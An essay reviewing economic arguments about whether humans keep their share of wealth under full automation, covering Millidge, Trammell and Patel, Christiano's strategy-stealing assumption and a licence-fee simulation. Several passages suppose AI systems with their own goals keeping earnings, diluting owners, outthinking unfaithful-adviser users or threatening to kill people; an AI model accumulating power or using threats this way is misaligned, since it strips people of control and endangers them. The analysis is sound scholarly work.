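The usual explanation for why firms raise money privately is that more of their value now lies in things like software and unpublished research. An outsider can count a factory's machines but can't easily judge whether a secret technique will work. If the firm published the details, competitors could copy them. A large investor can send experts to examine the technique in confidence, but someone with $5,000 to invest can't afford to. Small investors therefore offer less for the shares, so the firm raises its money privately.

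Firms go public mainly to reach a bigger pool of savings. Trammell and Patel point out that if a few people owned nearly everything, everyone else's savings would hardly be worth the cost of a listing. They add that AI could also make it easier for the public to buy in, by making secret technology easier to value or by making it cheap to pool many small investments.

The 19% is only a rough measure of what the public is missing in AI, because it covers every closely held corporation outside finance, including old family companies that have nothing to do with AI. A common figure for wealth in private businesses is even less useful here. Basic Income Today reports that the richest 1% own nearly half of all "private-company wealth", but in June 2026 the Federal Reserve relabelled that category "unincorporated businesses", because it covers partnerships and sole owners. Stakes in a private corporation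 such as OpenAI belong in the Federal Reserve's stock figures, which do not separate them from shares in listed companies.

### What an ordinary investor could buy in 2026

In December 2025, Trammell and Patel used Elon Musk's AI company xAI as an example of exclusion, because the sultan of Oman could invest in it directly and an American saving in a 401(k) could not. The example no longer held by October 2026, because SpaceX, the rocket company that absorbed xAI, had publicly traded shares.

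Other parts of the AI industry were publicly traded long before. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy shares in Alphabet, which owns Google and its Gemini models, or Nvidia, which designs the chips. These companies are large enough to dominate an ordinary index fund. International Business Times reported in October that third-quarter profits at S&P 500 companies were expected to rise by over 30%, with AI giants accounting for most of the increase. A saver who owns only an index fund has therefore had a substantial stake in the AI boom.

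OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, were both private when Trammell and Patel wrote their essay. Small investors could invest in such firms indirectly, for example by buying shares in Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI, but this gives them little exposure. Suppose a listed company worth $3 trillion owns a quarter of a private AI firm worth $500 billion. The stake is about 4% of the listed company's value. If the AI firm triples in value, its direct investors gain 200% and the listed company's shareholders gain about 8%.

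A later listing only partly makes up for this. If a firm grows from $1 billion to $500 billion while it is private and then doubles after it lists, early investors end up with a thousand times their money and the public with twice its money. But this example compares the public with people who picked a winner. Many private AI firms will fail, and their investors will lose everything. Small savers miss the average return on private AI firms, which is much lower than the return on the most successful one.

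As Davidson pointed out, this kind of exclusion favours some people over others. It doesn't by itself reduce the total share that people own.

### Why owning capital might not be enough

Beren Millidge (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that people as a whole would also lose their share, even if they owned all capital at the start and nobody broke the law.

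Before the Industrial Revolution, most capital was farmland. Factories and railways then earned far more than land, and industrialists who started with little became richer than the landowners. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, such as computing power and AI systems, along with others that nobody can foresee. People who own most of today's assets might be poorly placed to buy the new ones, because existing assets take time to sell and the new ones are hard to judge.

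Millidge argues that index funds would miss most of the growth in an economic revolution, because they hold established companies and the growth goes mostly to new ones. No fund holds every start-up, even in Silicon Valley. A few venture funds come close, but outsiders struggle to get into them, and when a pension fund does get in, several layers of fees reduce the returns that reach its members. Some new firms also need very little outside money. Many early industrialists borrowed enough for one mill and paid for the next out of profits, so they never sold shares that others could buy.

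Wealth could also leak from human owners to AI systems that keep part of what they earn. Suppose people own all the computers and rent them to independent AI systems at $10 an hour. One system can earn $11 from an hour of computing and another can earn $50. The second system keeps $40 and can start buying computers of its own. To stop this, the owners would have to agree not to compete and charge every system the most it could pay. In Millidge's account, feudal landlords came close to charging that much because they knew roughly what each field would yield. They did not know what a factory on the same land would earn, and owners of computers would know even less about what an AI system could do with their machines.

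Finally, Millidge argues that owners have little power over the managers who run their companies. An investor with a small stake in 500 firms has no reason to study any one of them closely, while the managers work on theirs every day. AI managers would also be faster and better informed than the people supervising them.

Losing control reduces the owners' wealth only if managers can take some of the profits for themselves. For example, if an AI manager could legally hold shares and received new ones worth 2% of the company every year, the original shareholders' stake would halve in about 34 years. An index fund's rules would not prevent this dilution.

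### How fast a leak drains a share

Millidge describes the result as a geometric decline. If entrants take 1% of all capital in each round of investment, incumbents hold 99% after one round, 98.01% after two, and 0.99^n after n rounds. Their share halves after 69 rounds, or after about seven if entrants take 10%. Millidge suspects that incumbents today keep less than half of new value, and at that rate they would lose more than half their share in a single round.

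The length of a round depends on how quickly capital turns over, because the calculation works only if all capital turns over each round and what people owned before no longer counts. Computer chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but buildings last for decades and land lasts longer. If a round takes five years, a 1% leak halves the incumbents' share in about 345 years, and a 10% leak does so in about 33.

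The decline is slower if old capital keeps its value and entrants take only a fraction of the new returns. Suppose AI systems get a fraction ℓ of everything that human-owned capital earns, both sides reinvest all their income, and both earn the same return. Human wealth then grows at only (1 − ℓ) times the rate of total wealth. By the time total wealth has multiplied by G, the human share is

human share = G^(−ℓ)

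| Leak | Rounds to halve the share, if all capital turns over | Growth in total wealth needed to halve it, if only new returns leak | Years this takes at 18% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | about 10^30-fold | about 420 |
| 10% | about 7 | about 1,000-fold | about 42 |
| 50% | 1 | 4-fold | about 8 |

The growth rate in the last column is the rate output eventually reaches in Korinek and Suh's baseline case. Millidge writes that keeping control of a growing economy is essentially impossible unless incumbents capture 100% of the new value. This is correct in the very long run, since any constant leak eventually takes their share to zero, but it is much less alarming as a forecast. With a 1% leak, people would still own more than half of everything after four centuries of extremely fast growth, while with a 50% leak they would lose their majority in under a decade. The size of the leak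 therefore matters far more than whether there is one, and nobody has measured it for AI systems.

Millidge's timescale is many decades or even centuries. During that time, Millidge expects most people to be better off in absolute terms, and people with a lot of capital to see it grow quickly.

### Whether the leak runs only one way

Both calculations assume that no wealth passes from AI systems back to people. In practice, AI systems with money would spend some of it on things that people own, such as land, electricity and patents, and would probably pay taxes. People would also start companies that took business from AI systems.

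Suppose that in each round AI systems gain 10% of what people own, and people gain 2% of what AI systems own. The human share then falls until it levels off at 2/(10 + 2), or about 17%. If the two rates were equal, it would settle at half, even if both were large. The human share would keep falling towards zero only if the rate at which people gain property from AI systems also fell towards zero, which could happen if AI systems came to trade almost entirely with each other.

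Some evidence suggests that newcomers keep little of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2.2% of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. Almost all of the rest went to customers, mostly as lower prices. When competitors copy a successful product, the profit on it soon disappears. Trammell and Patel cite the same work and give the example of railways, whose engineers and owners received little of the gains. Most went to people who bought and sold goods that had become cheap to transport.

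If AI follows this pattern, a family that cannot buy shares in AI companies will still benefit as a customer, provided it has an income to spend. That benefit raises its standard of living but does not necessarily add to its property. If an invention is worth $1 billion to society and the inventor keeps $22 million, the inventor can use that money to buy other assets. Customers receive the other $978 million mostly through lower prices, which add to their property only if they save the difference. Trammell and Patel also caution that developers of a new technology tend to do better than the average firm, and that firms built around the technology often own whatever is most useful alongside it. A railway company might have owned the warehouse by the station, and an AI company could own a data centre.

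### Whether the newcomers would be AI systems

Millidge's evidence for the leak is that mill owners overtook landlords in wealth, and the founders of internet companies overtook the heirs of older fortunes. In both cases, people still owned all of the world's capital. The human share would fall only if the newcomers were AIs that held property.

Trammell and Patel also expect AI systems to found and run new companies, but they conclude that the turnover of fortunes Millidge extrapolates would stop altogether. New fortunes now overtake old ones because the biggest gains often go to a founder who wasn't rich before. Once the founder is an AI system, the gains go to its owner, who can leave the system to an heir. The families who were rich at the start would then stay rich.

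Both arguments hold given their assumptions, but they differ over whether the AI entrepreneur can keep what it earns. That depends partly on the law and partly on whether owners can keep control of their systems. Millidge concedes that companies have little direct economic incentive to build AI systems with independent goals, since a system that does what its owner wants is more useful. Systems with independent goals are more likely to come from mistakes, from people who mean harm, or from firms that keep granting their systems a little more autonomy. Wealth passing to AI systems themselves is therefore a possibility that needs its own explanation, whereas Millidge presents it as the default result of fast growth.

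### What happened to the landed aristocracy

The main historical comparison in Millidge's essay is with the landowning aristocracy, which held most capital and political power when the Industrial Revolution began. Millidge writes that the aristocracy had become a minor force at best within 100 to 200 years, and that in many countries this happened peacefully.

British wealth records support part of this. In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century*, Piketty estimates that farmland made up nearly two thirds of Britain's national capital in the 18th century and makes up less than 2% now. A family that kept its farmland and bought nothing else would have lost almost all of its share of national capital, much as Millidge says.

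It took a long time, though. The historian W. D. Rubinstein studied the fortunes that rich Britons left when they died, and found that landowners were still more than half of the very wealthiest until about 1880, a century after Britain got cotton mills. Many of these families had, in effect, owned a share of the new economy by accident, because their land had coal under it or a growing city next to it. The Grosvenor family, who owned farmland on the edge of London, are still among the richest people in Britain because the city spread over it.

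The steep decline came afterwards, and competition from industrialists was only one of the causes. From the 1870s, cheap grain shipped from America by rail and steamer cut farm rents, which fits Millidge's account of new technology making old capital less valuable. Parliament also introduced a new estate duty in 1894 and raised the rates sharply in the twentieth century, so many heirs had to sell land to pay it. That cause does not fit Millidge's account, because a tax is a political decision and could equally fall on AI owners or AI systems.

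According to Piketty's figures, the richest 1% of Britons owned a larger share of the country's wealth in 1910 than in 1810. Industrialisation changed who was rich but did not make wealth less concentrated, which is closer to the outcome Trammell and Patel predict.

The comparison also leaves out the main difference between a mill owner and an AI system, which is that someone owns the AI system and has a claim on what it earns. A mill owner was a free man who could keep what he made, so a duke had no claim on a mill's profits unless he had invested in it. If the dukes had owned the industrialists, the mills' profits would have gone to the dukes for as long as the law allowed it.

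## How saving and returns change shares of wealth

An industrialist whose fortune grows by 10% a year will eventually overtake a duke whose fortune grows by 3%, even if they never do business with each other. The same arithmetic applies to households, AI owners and property-holding AI systems. Leaving wages aside, the growth of each owner's wealth depends only on the return on its assets and its spending rate.

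### The equation and a worked example

If a group earns a return r on its wealth and consumes a fraction c of it each year, its wealth grows at the rate r − c. The ratio of one group's wealth to another's therefore changes at the rate

(r₁ − c₁) − (r₂ − c₂)

Suppose people own 99% of all wealth and a second group owns 1%. Both earn 10% a year on their wealth. People consume 3% of their wealth each year and the second group consumes nothing. The ratio of people's wealth to the second group's starts at 99 and shrinks at 3% a year, so the two groups are equally wealthy after ln(99)/0.03 years, or about 153. By then, people's wealth has grown at 7% a year to roughly 45,000 times its starting value.

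If the second group earns 12% instead of 10%, the gap widens from three points to five and parity comes after about 92 years.

| Years | Human share, equal returns | Human share, second group earns 12% | Human wealth, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 1 |
| 50 | 96% | 89% | 33 |
| 100 | 83% | 40% | 1,100 |
| 150 | 52% | 5% | 36,000 |
| 200 | 20% | 0.4% | 1.2 million |

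With equal returns, the human share falls by only three percentage points in the first 50 years, so someone looking only at that period could easily conclude that little was changing.

When both groups earn the same return, it cancels out, so the second group takes 153 years to catch up whether the return is 5% or 2%. The return does determine whether people get poorer. At 5%, their wealth grows about 21-fold before parity. At 2%, they consume more than they earn, so if they start with $99 and the second group starts with $1, they have about $21 left when the second group catches up.

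The time to parity depends heavily on the second group consuming nothing. If it consumed 2% of its wealth a year, parity would take about 460 years, and if it consumed 3%, the shares would never change. A yearly tax of 3% on its wealth would also keep the shares constant if it consumed nothing. Very rich people can consume close to 0% of their wealth, but it is less obvious that a property-holding AI would. The AI presumably has some use for its assets, and any use that doesn't produce further income counts as consumption in this equation.

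According to Piketty, the rich save a larger share of their income because they need less of it for necessities. Trammell and Patel doubt that this is the main reason, because saving rates keep rising all the way up the income distribution, far above the level at which people struggle to afford necessities. They don't offer another explanation, but their argument doesn't depend on one. If some owners persistently save more than others after full automation, for whatever reason, their wealth will grow relative to that of the others.

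### Saving out of wages

Someone with no assets gains nothing from a 10% return, because 10% of zero is zero. Wages are how most people get past zero. For a group that works, the growth rate of wealth has an extra term:

growth of wealth = r − c + (saving out of wages ÷ wealth)

If a group's assets are worth five years' pay and it saves a tenth of that pay, its saving adds two percentage points to the annual growth of its wealth. In the worked example, this would cut the gap in growth rates from three points to one and lengthen the time to parity from 153 years to 460, provided pay grew as fast as wealth. If the group lost its wages, it would lose those two points.

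Sachs, Benzell and Lagarda (2018), in *A One-Sector Model of Robotic Immiserization*, worked out what happens to saving when machines push wages down. In their overlapping-generations model, a young generation and an old one are alive at the same time. People work while young, save a fixed fraction of their pay, and live on those savings when old.

Firms in the model can produce goods with workers and ordinary machines, or with robots alone. A unit of capital put into robots yields θ units of output. Investors move their money until both kinds of capital pay the same, so when robots improve, ordinary machines have to earn more too, and investors buy fewer of them. Each worker then has less equipment, and the wage falls to

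w = (1 − ε)(ε/θ)^(ε/(1 − ε))

where ε is the share of income that machines receive in the firms that still employ people.

If ε is one third and robots become twice as productive, wages fall by 29%. In this model, workers save a fixed fraction of their wages and all capital comes from those savings, so the next generation has 29% less capital to work with.

Workers save less, but their savings earn twice the return, so they can consume 41% more in retirement. This doesn't make up for their lost wages if ε/(1 − ε) is larger than the fraction of pay they save when young, in which case their lifetime welfare falls. With ε at one third, workers are worse off unless they save more than half their pay, which hardly anyone does. The generation that earned the old wages and retired on the new returns gains regardless of these numbers.

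In an earlier paper with a more general model, *Robots*, Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) found that small improvements in robots could lower welfare while large ones raised it in the long run. Harm was more likely when people saved little and when automated goods were close substitutes for other goods. Using a related model in *Robots Are Us*, Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues similarly found that smart machines can leave everyone worse off in the long run unless governments redistribute.

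These models have an important gap in how they treat ownership. In the 2018 version nobody inherits anything, so retired workers own all the capital in every period, however little there is. The model explains why households would stop buying assets, but it includes no one else to buy them. If it included a family that lived on its returns, left the rest to its heirs and reinvested enough for its fortune to grow, that family would eventually own nearly everything, because the workers' savings would stay at a fixed, lower level.

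Trammell and Patel write that wealth now passes between generations mainly because the young save out of wages, and the capital they build up raises the next generation's wages. Once wages no longer depend on capital in this way, they expect a child's wealth to depend on how much the parents have per child and how much of it they pass on. Unless parents start giving earlier, people could be orders of magnitude richer in their last two or three decades than in all the years before. Trammell and Patel also expect that a family that spends its fortune will have essentially no way to earn another.

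### The most patient household

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, modelled where unequal saving leads when households differ in patience, which economists measure with a discount rate. A household with a discount rate of 3% will wait a year for its money if the reward is at least 3%. In the model's steady state, the most patient household owns all the capital and everyone else lives on wages.

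Suppose one household has a discount rate of 3% and another 4%. Both save while the return on capital is high, and the return falls as capital accumulates. At 3.5%, the second household no longer finds waiting worthwhile and starts to sell its capital. The first keeps buying until the return falls to 3%, and by then the second has sold everything.

The result requires that each household's patience stays constant and that households face no uncertainty and cannot borrow against future wages. The return on capital must also fall as capital accumulates. The ban on borrowing protects the impatient household's wages, so it loses only its assets. If full automation eliminated those wages, the household would have nothing left.

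If the return never fell, the outcome would be gentler. A household with logarithmic preferences, the standard textbook case, consumes a fraction of its wealth each year equal to its discount rate. At a steady return of 10%, a household with a discount rate of 3% would consume 3% of its wealth and grow 7% richer each year, while one with a discount rate of 1% would grow 9% richer. The more patient household's share would still tend to 100%, but the other household would get rich too. The 3% spending rate in the worked example could therefore be a choice people are happy with.

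### Better forecasts

Accurate prediction, like patience, can increase a trader's share of wealth. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that among equally patient traders who choose how much to save, those who predict accurately end up with the wealth. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to traders who differ in patience. Patience and accuracy alone then determine who keeps a share of the wealth in the long run, regardless of attitudes to risk.

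In a later survey, Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, combine the two in what they call a survival index:

survival index = log(discount factor) − Σ p log(p/q)

The discount factor is close to 1 minus the discount rate. The sum measures how far the trader's probabilities, q, are from the true ones, p, and is zero when they match. A trader vanishes if their index is below the highest in the market.

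Suppose the traders bet on a fair coin and one of them thinks heads has a 60% chance. The sum comes to about 0.02, so this error costs the trader as much in each round as consuming an extra 2% of wealth would. If the mistaken trader started with 99% of the wealth and everyone was equally patient, it would take about 225 rounds to lose the majority. That is longer than anyone plans for if there is one round a year, but less than eight months if there is one a day. However, the model assumes that traders put all their savings into every round, and investors don't stake their savings on daily events this way.

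These results hold only under conditions that a fast-growing AI economy would probably not meet. Where the conditions are met, AI systems would seem to have an advantage, because they could plausibly forecast better than people and might be willing to wait.

Accurate forecasters may lose wealth to less accurate ones if markets are incomplete, meaning that traders can't buy or sell a claim on every possible event. Suppose some investors are wildly optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. If others could bet against it, they would take the optimists' money. If they can't, the high price makes saving look like a poor deal, so they sensibly consume more and save less, while the optimists keep saving and end up with the wealth. Shares in private AI companies, for example, are hard to bet against.

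Complete markets also let people sell their future income in advance. In the theorem, traders who receive income in every period can still end up consuming almost nothing, because they have already sold that income to someone more patient. Becker's households cannot sell their future income, and neither can most real workers, since courts generally won't enforce a contract that hands over a lifetime's pay.

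The total size of the economy also has to stay within fixed limits. When it grows without limit, the shape of people's preferences matters, as Yan (2008) also found in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*. Some people strongly prefer a steady standard of living to one that starts low and ends high, so if they expect to be much richer later, they want to spend more now.

A strong preference for steady consumption can outweigh patience. At a steady return of 10%, a household with a discount rate of 1% and a coefficient of 3 for this preference (logarithmic preferences have 1) consumes 7% of its wealth each year. A less patient household, with a discount rate of 3% and logarithmic preferences, consumes only 3%, so its wealth grows faster and eventually overtakes the first household's. In a booming economy, an owner that cares about the future may therefore lose share of wealth to one that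 cares less about it but is more willing to let its consumption start low and rise later.

Massari (2013), in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, gives a counterexample to one of the 2006 theorems, which stated a sufficient condition for a trader's share to fall to zero when traders learn and differ in patience. The basic results for traders with fixed beliefs do not depend on that theorem.

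### Risk and the Kelly rule

Even if owners have the same patience and forecasts, their wealth can grow at different rates because some take more risk. The Kelly rule (1956) gives the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and therefore its long-run growth rate. For a bet that either doubles the stake or loses it, the rule is to stake a fraction 2p − 1 of one's wealth, where p is the chance of winning, so a bettor with a 60% chance would stake 20%.

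The table follows four gamblers who each start with $1 and make this bet 100 times, winning 60 of them.

| Fraction staked each time | Expected gain per bet | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | $2.40 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 4% | $7.50 |
| 50% | 10% | $0.03 |
| 100% | 20% | $0 |

The gambler who stakes half their money each time has a higher expected gain per bet than the Kelly gambler but is almost certain to be ruined. The expected gain is high only because a few such gamblers win far more often than the odds predict.

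Trammell and Patel conclude from this that if everyone saves at the same rate and has access to the same investments, and at least some people invest roughly as Kelly prescribes, the probability that those people own at least 99% of the world's wealth, or any other fraction short of all of it, tends to 1 over time. They add that the rule isn't optimal in any wider sense. A pensioner who stakes less than Kelly recommends in order to worry less is making no mistake, but will eventually own a smaller share.

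The combined share of any finite group of gamblers, however large, tends to zero over time. Economists have argued that a large enough group of badly informed investors could keep its share up because some of them would get lucky. Blume and Easley show that this argument wrongly assumes an infinite number of investors.

In a real market, the odds are prices, which depend on who is betting. Blume and Easley found that the winner in such a market is the trader whose share of wealth has the highest expected growth rate. A trader can achieve this by saving at least as large a fraction of wealth as anyone else and dividing the savings according to the true probabilities. Rational people who prefer another portfolio can lose everything to someone who follows this rule, even if that person has no good reason for following it.

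Trammell and Patel add that investors must also be able to stick to their plan. Families already use trusts that pay descendants an income without letting them spend the capital, and the two expect this to become more common, partly because an AI system may be much easier to bind to a policy than a person. They therefore expect wealth to concentrate among those who start out richest, save most, follow the Kelly criterion most closely, and can best commit themselves and their heirs to carrying on. They suggest that anyone who isn't already among the richest take unusually large risks, which will probably end in bankruptcy but offer the only chance of catching up.

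These results describe what happens eventually, and Trammell and Patel give no dates. The wait could be long. In the worked example, a gap of three percentage points a year takes a century and a half to overturn a 99% majority. Over that time, a war or a new tax might well affect shares of wealth more than people's discount rates do.

### How unequal returns are in practice

The best evidence that some people earn persistently higher returns than others comes from Norway, where tax records cover the whole population. Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020) studied 12 years of these records in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth*. Individuals' average returns on net worth had a standard deviation of 22.1% and rose with wealth.

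Returns differ partly because some people hold shares and others keep their money in the bank, but they differed even among people who held the same narrow type of asset. Luck also explains only part of the difference. Fagereng and colleagues found that a permanent component, specific to each individual, accounted for 60% of the variation that their analysis could explain. Below the 95th percentile of wealth, this component was the main reason that wealthier people earned higher returns. At the top, the reward for taking risks mattered as well.

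The Norwegian standard deviation of 22.1% and the two-point gap in the worked example measure different things. The standard deviation describes differences between individuals, many of which cancel out when people are grouped together, while the equation requires a gap between whole groups that lasts for decades. The study makes a lasting gap of a few points between richer and poorer households look plausible, but it contains no evidence about AI systems, because they held none of the assets.

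Fagereng and colleagues also found that the permanent component was only mildly correlated between parents and children. A gifted investor's children are often ordinary investors, which slows the growth of family fortunes. An AI that held property would not have to die and leave it to heirs, so any such advantage it had could last much longer.

How far AI would narrow these gaps among people depends on why they exist. If some people are better at choosing investments, a good AI adviser could close much of the gap cheaply, but it could do little for small savers if laws or minimum investments keep them out of private firms. Trammell and Patel expect people who spend the same amount on AI advice to get equally good advice eventually, though early on, a trading firm with years of private knowledge might do better with the same tools. A large fund could still afford more advice than a small saver.

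### Whether people could copy the winning strategy

If AI systems could come to own the world by saving everything and investing well, people could tell their own AI systems to do the same. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, developed this idea in a 2019 essay, *The Strategy-Stealing Assumption*. The assumption is that whatever strategy an AI with its own goals uses to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources can use an equivalent one and gain about as much influence.

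The argument relies on symmetry. Suppose people control 99% of all resources and such an AI controls 1%. Divide the people into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group has advisers as capable as the AI and follows an equally good strategy, no group should end up with less than the AI. People should therefore keep about 99% of all resources.

The worked example is consistent with this. Both groups earn 10%, so people have copied the other group's investments, but they still lose their majority because they spend more. To copy its spending as well, they would have to consume nothing, which would leave them little reason to own the wealth.

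Christiano answers that caring less about the long run causes people a one-time loss but doesn't change the basic dynamics. For example, suppose people put half of their wealth into a reserve that reinvests everything, and live on the other half, consuming 6% of it a year. Their initial consumption is the same as before. The reserve grows at 10%, as fast as the AI's holdings, so it stays 49.5 times as large as those holdings. The half they live on grows at only 4%, so it shrinks to almost nothing as a share of the total. The human share therefore settles at about 98%. Even if people put only a tenth of their wealth into the reserve, their share settles at about 91%.

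The drawback is that their consumption grows at 4% a year instead of 7%, and nobody may spend the reserve while the competition lasts. People would have to set it up early, while they still owned nearly everything, and stop later generations from voting to spend it. Existing law doesn't help much. In the United States, charitable foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel call this requirement close to meaningless if returns are many times higher, and point out that foundations can largely get around it. With returns that high, a foundation that really paid out 5% would still grow, but about five percentage points a year more slowly than an owner that earned the same return and paid out nothing.

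Christiano listed many ways the assumption could fail. The most important is that people might not know how to build advisers that are both highly capable and faithful to them. An AI with its own goals would then be able to outthink its human competitors. People might also hand resources to a badly designed system because it seemed a good idea at the time. And an AI could threaten to kill people, who might be unable to make an equivalent threat because the AI may be less fragile than they are.

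In a discussion with Christiano, Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, argued that an adviser that respects its client's wishes will also respect the client's mistakes, including a refusal to follow an investment strategy the client can't understand. Christiano replied that the client need not choose the strategy. The client could just ask for money and continued control over it, and leave the details to the adviser. This seems a good reply for people willing to delegate that much, although it depends heavily on the adviser being trustworthy.

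In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists*, Wei Dai also disputes the symmetry argument itself, which assumes that one side's gain is always the other's loss. The counterexample is a game in which at most one of two players, A and B, can win. A values its own victory at 3 and B's at 2, while B values its own victory at 3 and A's at 0. Both value joint ruin at 0. Each player in turn can press a button that gives that player a 60% chance of winning but carries a 40% chance of ruin for both. If neither presses it, each has a 50% chance of winning.

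B would press, because B prefers a 60% chance of winning to a 50% chance. A knows this. Pressing first is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A, waiting for B to press is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. B wins everything without pressing the button. A can't copy B's strategy, because A minds ruin more than defeat.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that if people had almost completely solved alignment, the contest for long-run resources would be close to zero-sum, with a few notable exceptions. Another participant said that people who invoke strategy-stealing mostly use it as a starting point, then look for specific reasons it would fail and ask how much each one matters.

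Used that way, the assumption holds fairly well for lawful markets. Property law forbids the most frightening exceptions, such as threats to kill people or wreck the economy, but milder versions are legal. A company that can bear years of losses may win a price war against one that can't, much as B wins the game, and the weaker company may agree to a sale before the price war begins.

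## A simulation of AI licence fees spent on buying assets

If two groups differ only in how much they save and earn, the poorer one may need a century or more to catch up. It can catch up sooner if the richer group also pays it a yearly fee, which it can spend on the richer group's assets. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country, loosely based on Britain, that rents its AI from a foreign company. The company uses the licence fees to buy the country's capital. If the country doesn't tax the fees, foreigners end up owning about 69% of its capital without anyone breaking the law.

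### How the simulation works

The simulation follows 2,000 households for 600 periods. Its depreciation and interest rates are annual, so a period is roughly a year. The other parties are a government, a single firm representing all the country's businesses, and the rest of the world. Every payment from one account goes into another, so money can't appear from nowhere or vanish.

Half of the households do routine work alongside robots, and the other, more skilled half do cognitive work alongside AI. Machines start out doing half the tasks in each kind of work. Robots begin to spread in period 60 and eventually do about 95% of routine tasks. AI begins to spread in period 110, but it spreads faster and eventually does about 99% of cognitive tasks. Robots depreciate by 5% a year, and AI hardware depreciates by 18% because chips become obsolete quickly.

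People and machines are complements within each kind of work (the elasticity of substitution is 0.6), and workers still receive about 40% of income at the end of the simulation. Households spend 85% of their wages, 35% of their income from capital and a small fraction of their wealth. Some households persistently earn better returns than others, as in the Norwegian tax records.

Competition limits what robots and data centres earn because anyone can build more of them, but only the owner of a leading AI model can supply that model. Wossnig therefore lets the owner charge a licence fee, the rent, on top of the cost of the computers. The fee equals a quarter of the value added in cognitive work (the value of its output minus the cost of bought-in supplies). The quarter is an assumption, loosely based on research that found average US markups over marginal cost rose from 21% in 1980 to 61% in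 2016. Other economists dispute that research.

### Following one payment

Suppose a British insurer now uses AI to handle claims, and the work adds £100 of value. £25 of that goes to the AI company's foreign parent as a licence fee. The insurer deducts the fee as a business cost, so Britain doesn't charge corporation tax on it.

The AI company now has £25 in a British bank account. In the basic version of the model it can't spend the money on British goods, so it buys shares. Some are new shares that firms issue to pay for machines. Others come from households that have run short of cash and sell at book value (the value of the machines behind the shares). A household might sell £25 of shares and spend the cash on groceries. The next year the AI company collects another fee and also has a claim on profits from the shares it bought the year before.

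The AI company gets richer when it collects the fee, since buying shares only exchanges money for assets of equal value. In the growth equation for wealth, the fee works like saving out of wages because it adds to the company's assets regardless of how much the company already owns.

In the mature economy, the fee is about 13% of national output each year. Foreign ownership rises towards 80% of the capital stock while AI is spreading, then settles near 69%. It probably stays below 100% because residents keep saving and the AI company must spend part of each fee replacing worn-out machines. By then, capital is worth roughly 8 to 10 years of output, so the foreign stake equals about 40 to 50 years of fees.

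Owning 69% of the country's capital would give the AI company a great deal of control over businesses but hardly any extra income. Wossnig finds that the return on local capital in the mature economy is slightly negative, because competition has driven down what machines earn. Nearly all the lasting profit is in the licence fee, which the company had before it bought any shares. A real investor would look for something better to buy, but the simulated one follows a fixed rule and has nowhere else to put the money.

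### What different taxes do

Wossnig compares several taxes in this economy. One is a withholding tax, which a country collects on a payment as it leaves the country. In the version below, the government pays the proceeds straight back to residents in equal amounts.

| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Inequality of residents' wealth (Gini) | Foreign share of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax on AI or robots | 0 | 0.544 | 69% |
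| 15% tax on robots' income | 1.5 | 0.540 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 0.535 | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax on the fee, rebated | 4.0 | 0.506 | 40% |
| Robot tax and levy together | 5.2 | 0.531 | 48% |

The robot tax is easy to collect because a robot has to be where it works, but it falls on machines that earn only an ordinary return and not on the licence fee, so the purchases continue almost as before. Moving the servers also makes no difference in the long run. With 80% of the AI hardware abroad, the untaxed foreign share is still 69%.

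The withholding tax slows the purchases much more than the levy does, although the two raise similar sums. The table suggests that this is because the withholding tax takes more from the licence fee. All of the withholding tax, worth 4% of output, comes out of the fee. The 10% levy raises 3.7% of output, so it must apply to AI revenue worth about 37% of output, and only about a third of that revenue is the licence fee. If the levy falls evenly on all of it, the AI company's fee shrinks by only about 1.3% of output. The drawback of the withholding tax is that the government saves nothing. Its net worth stays at 0.9 times annual output, whereas the levy raises it to 2.8 times.

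These figures assume that the AI company doesn't react. When Wossnig applies the full set of taxes and makes it easier for the company to record its fee in a low-tax country, revenue falls from 7.6% of output to 5.3%, and the foreign share rises from 34% to 48%. In a version where the company supplies less AI, output drops to about 78% of its untaxed level, but this number is only a rough guide because Wossnig had to cap the yearly loss to keep the result credible. A 30% withholding tax is also higher than most tax treaties allow.

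### The same economy with owners at home

Wossnig also runs the model with the AI company's owners living in the country, as most owners of OpenAI and Anthropic do in the United States. The fee is the same size but goes to residents. Foreign ownership stays flat, and wealth inequality among residents is higher than when the owners are foreign. The Gini coefficient is about 0.60 instead of 0.54, and the richest tenth hold 47% of wealth instead of 44%.

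The figure is lower under foreign ownership because the people who collect the fee live in San Francisco and don't appear in Britain's statistics. They are just as rich, and residents as a group are worse off.

The richest 1% hold about 17% in both cases, which is hard to believe. This is because the model simplifies by dividing the fee among residents in proportion to the shares they own in the whole economy, so someone with an ordinary index fund receives part of the AI company's profits. Stakes in private AI companies are much more concentrated than that, so the model probably understates how much the very richest would gain. A 5% wealth tax brings inequality back to about the level of the foreign-owner case, because the tax authority can tax the owners and their assets.

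### The run without a licence fee

An earlier version of the model has no licence fee and only one kind of capital, 60% of which foreigners own at the start. Although automation again becomes almost complete, their stake falls below 5% by about period 170, even without a special tax on their income. A 25% tax on that income brings the date forward to about period 130, and a 50% tax to about period 113.

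Foreigners reinvest most of their profits in this run, but residents and the government buy most of the newly issued shares. The government is the biggest buyer. It collects a 30% income tax, runs a surplus, and gradually acquires what the foreigners used to own.

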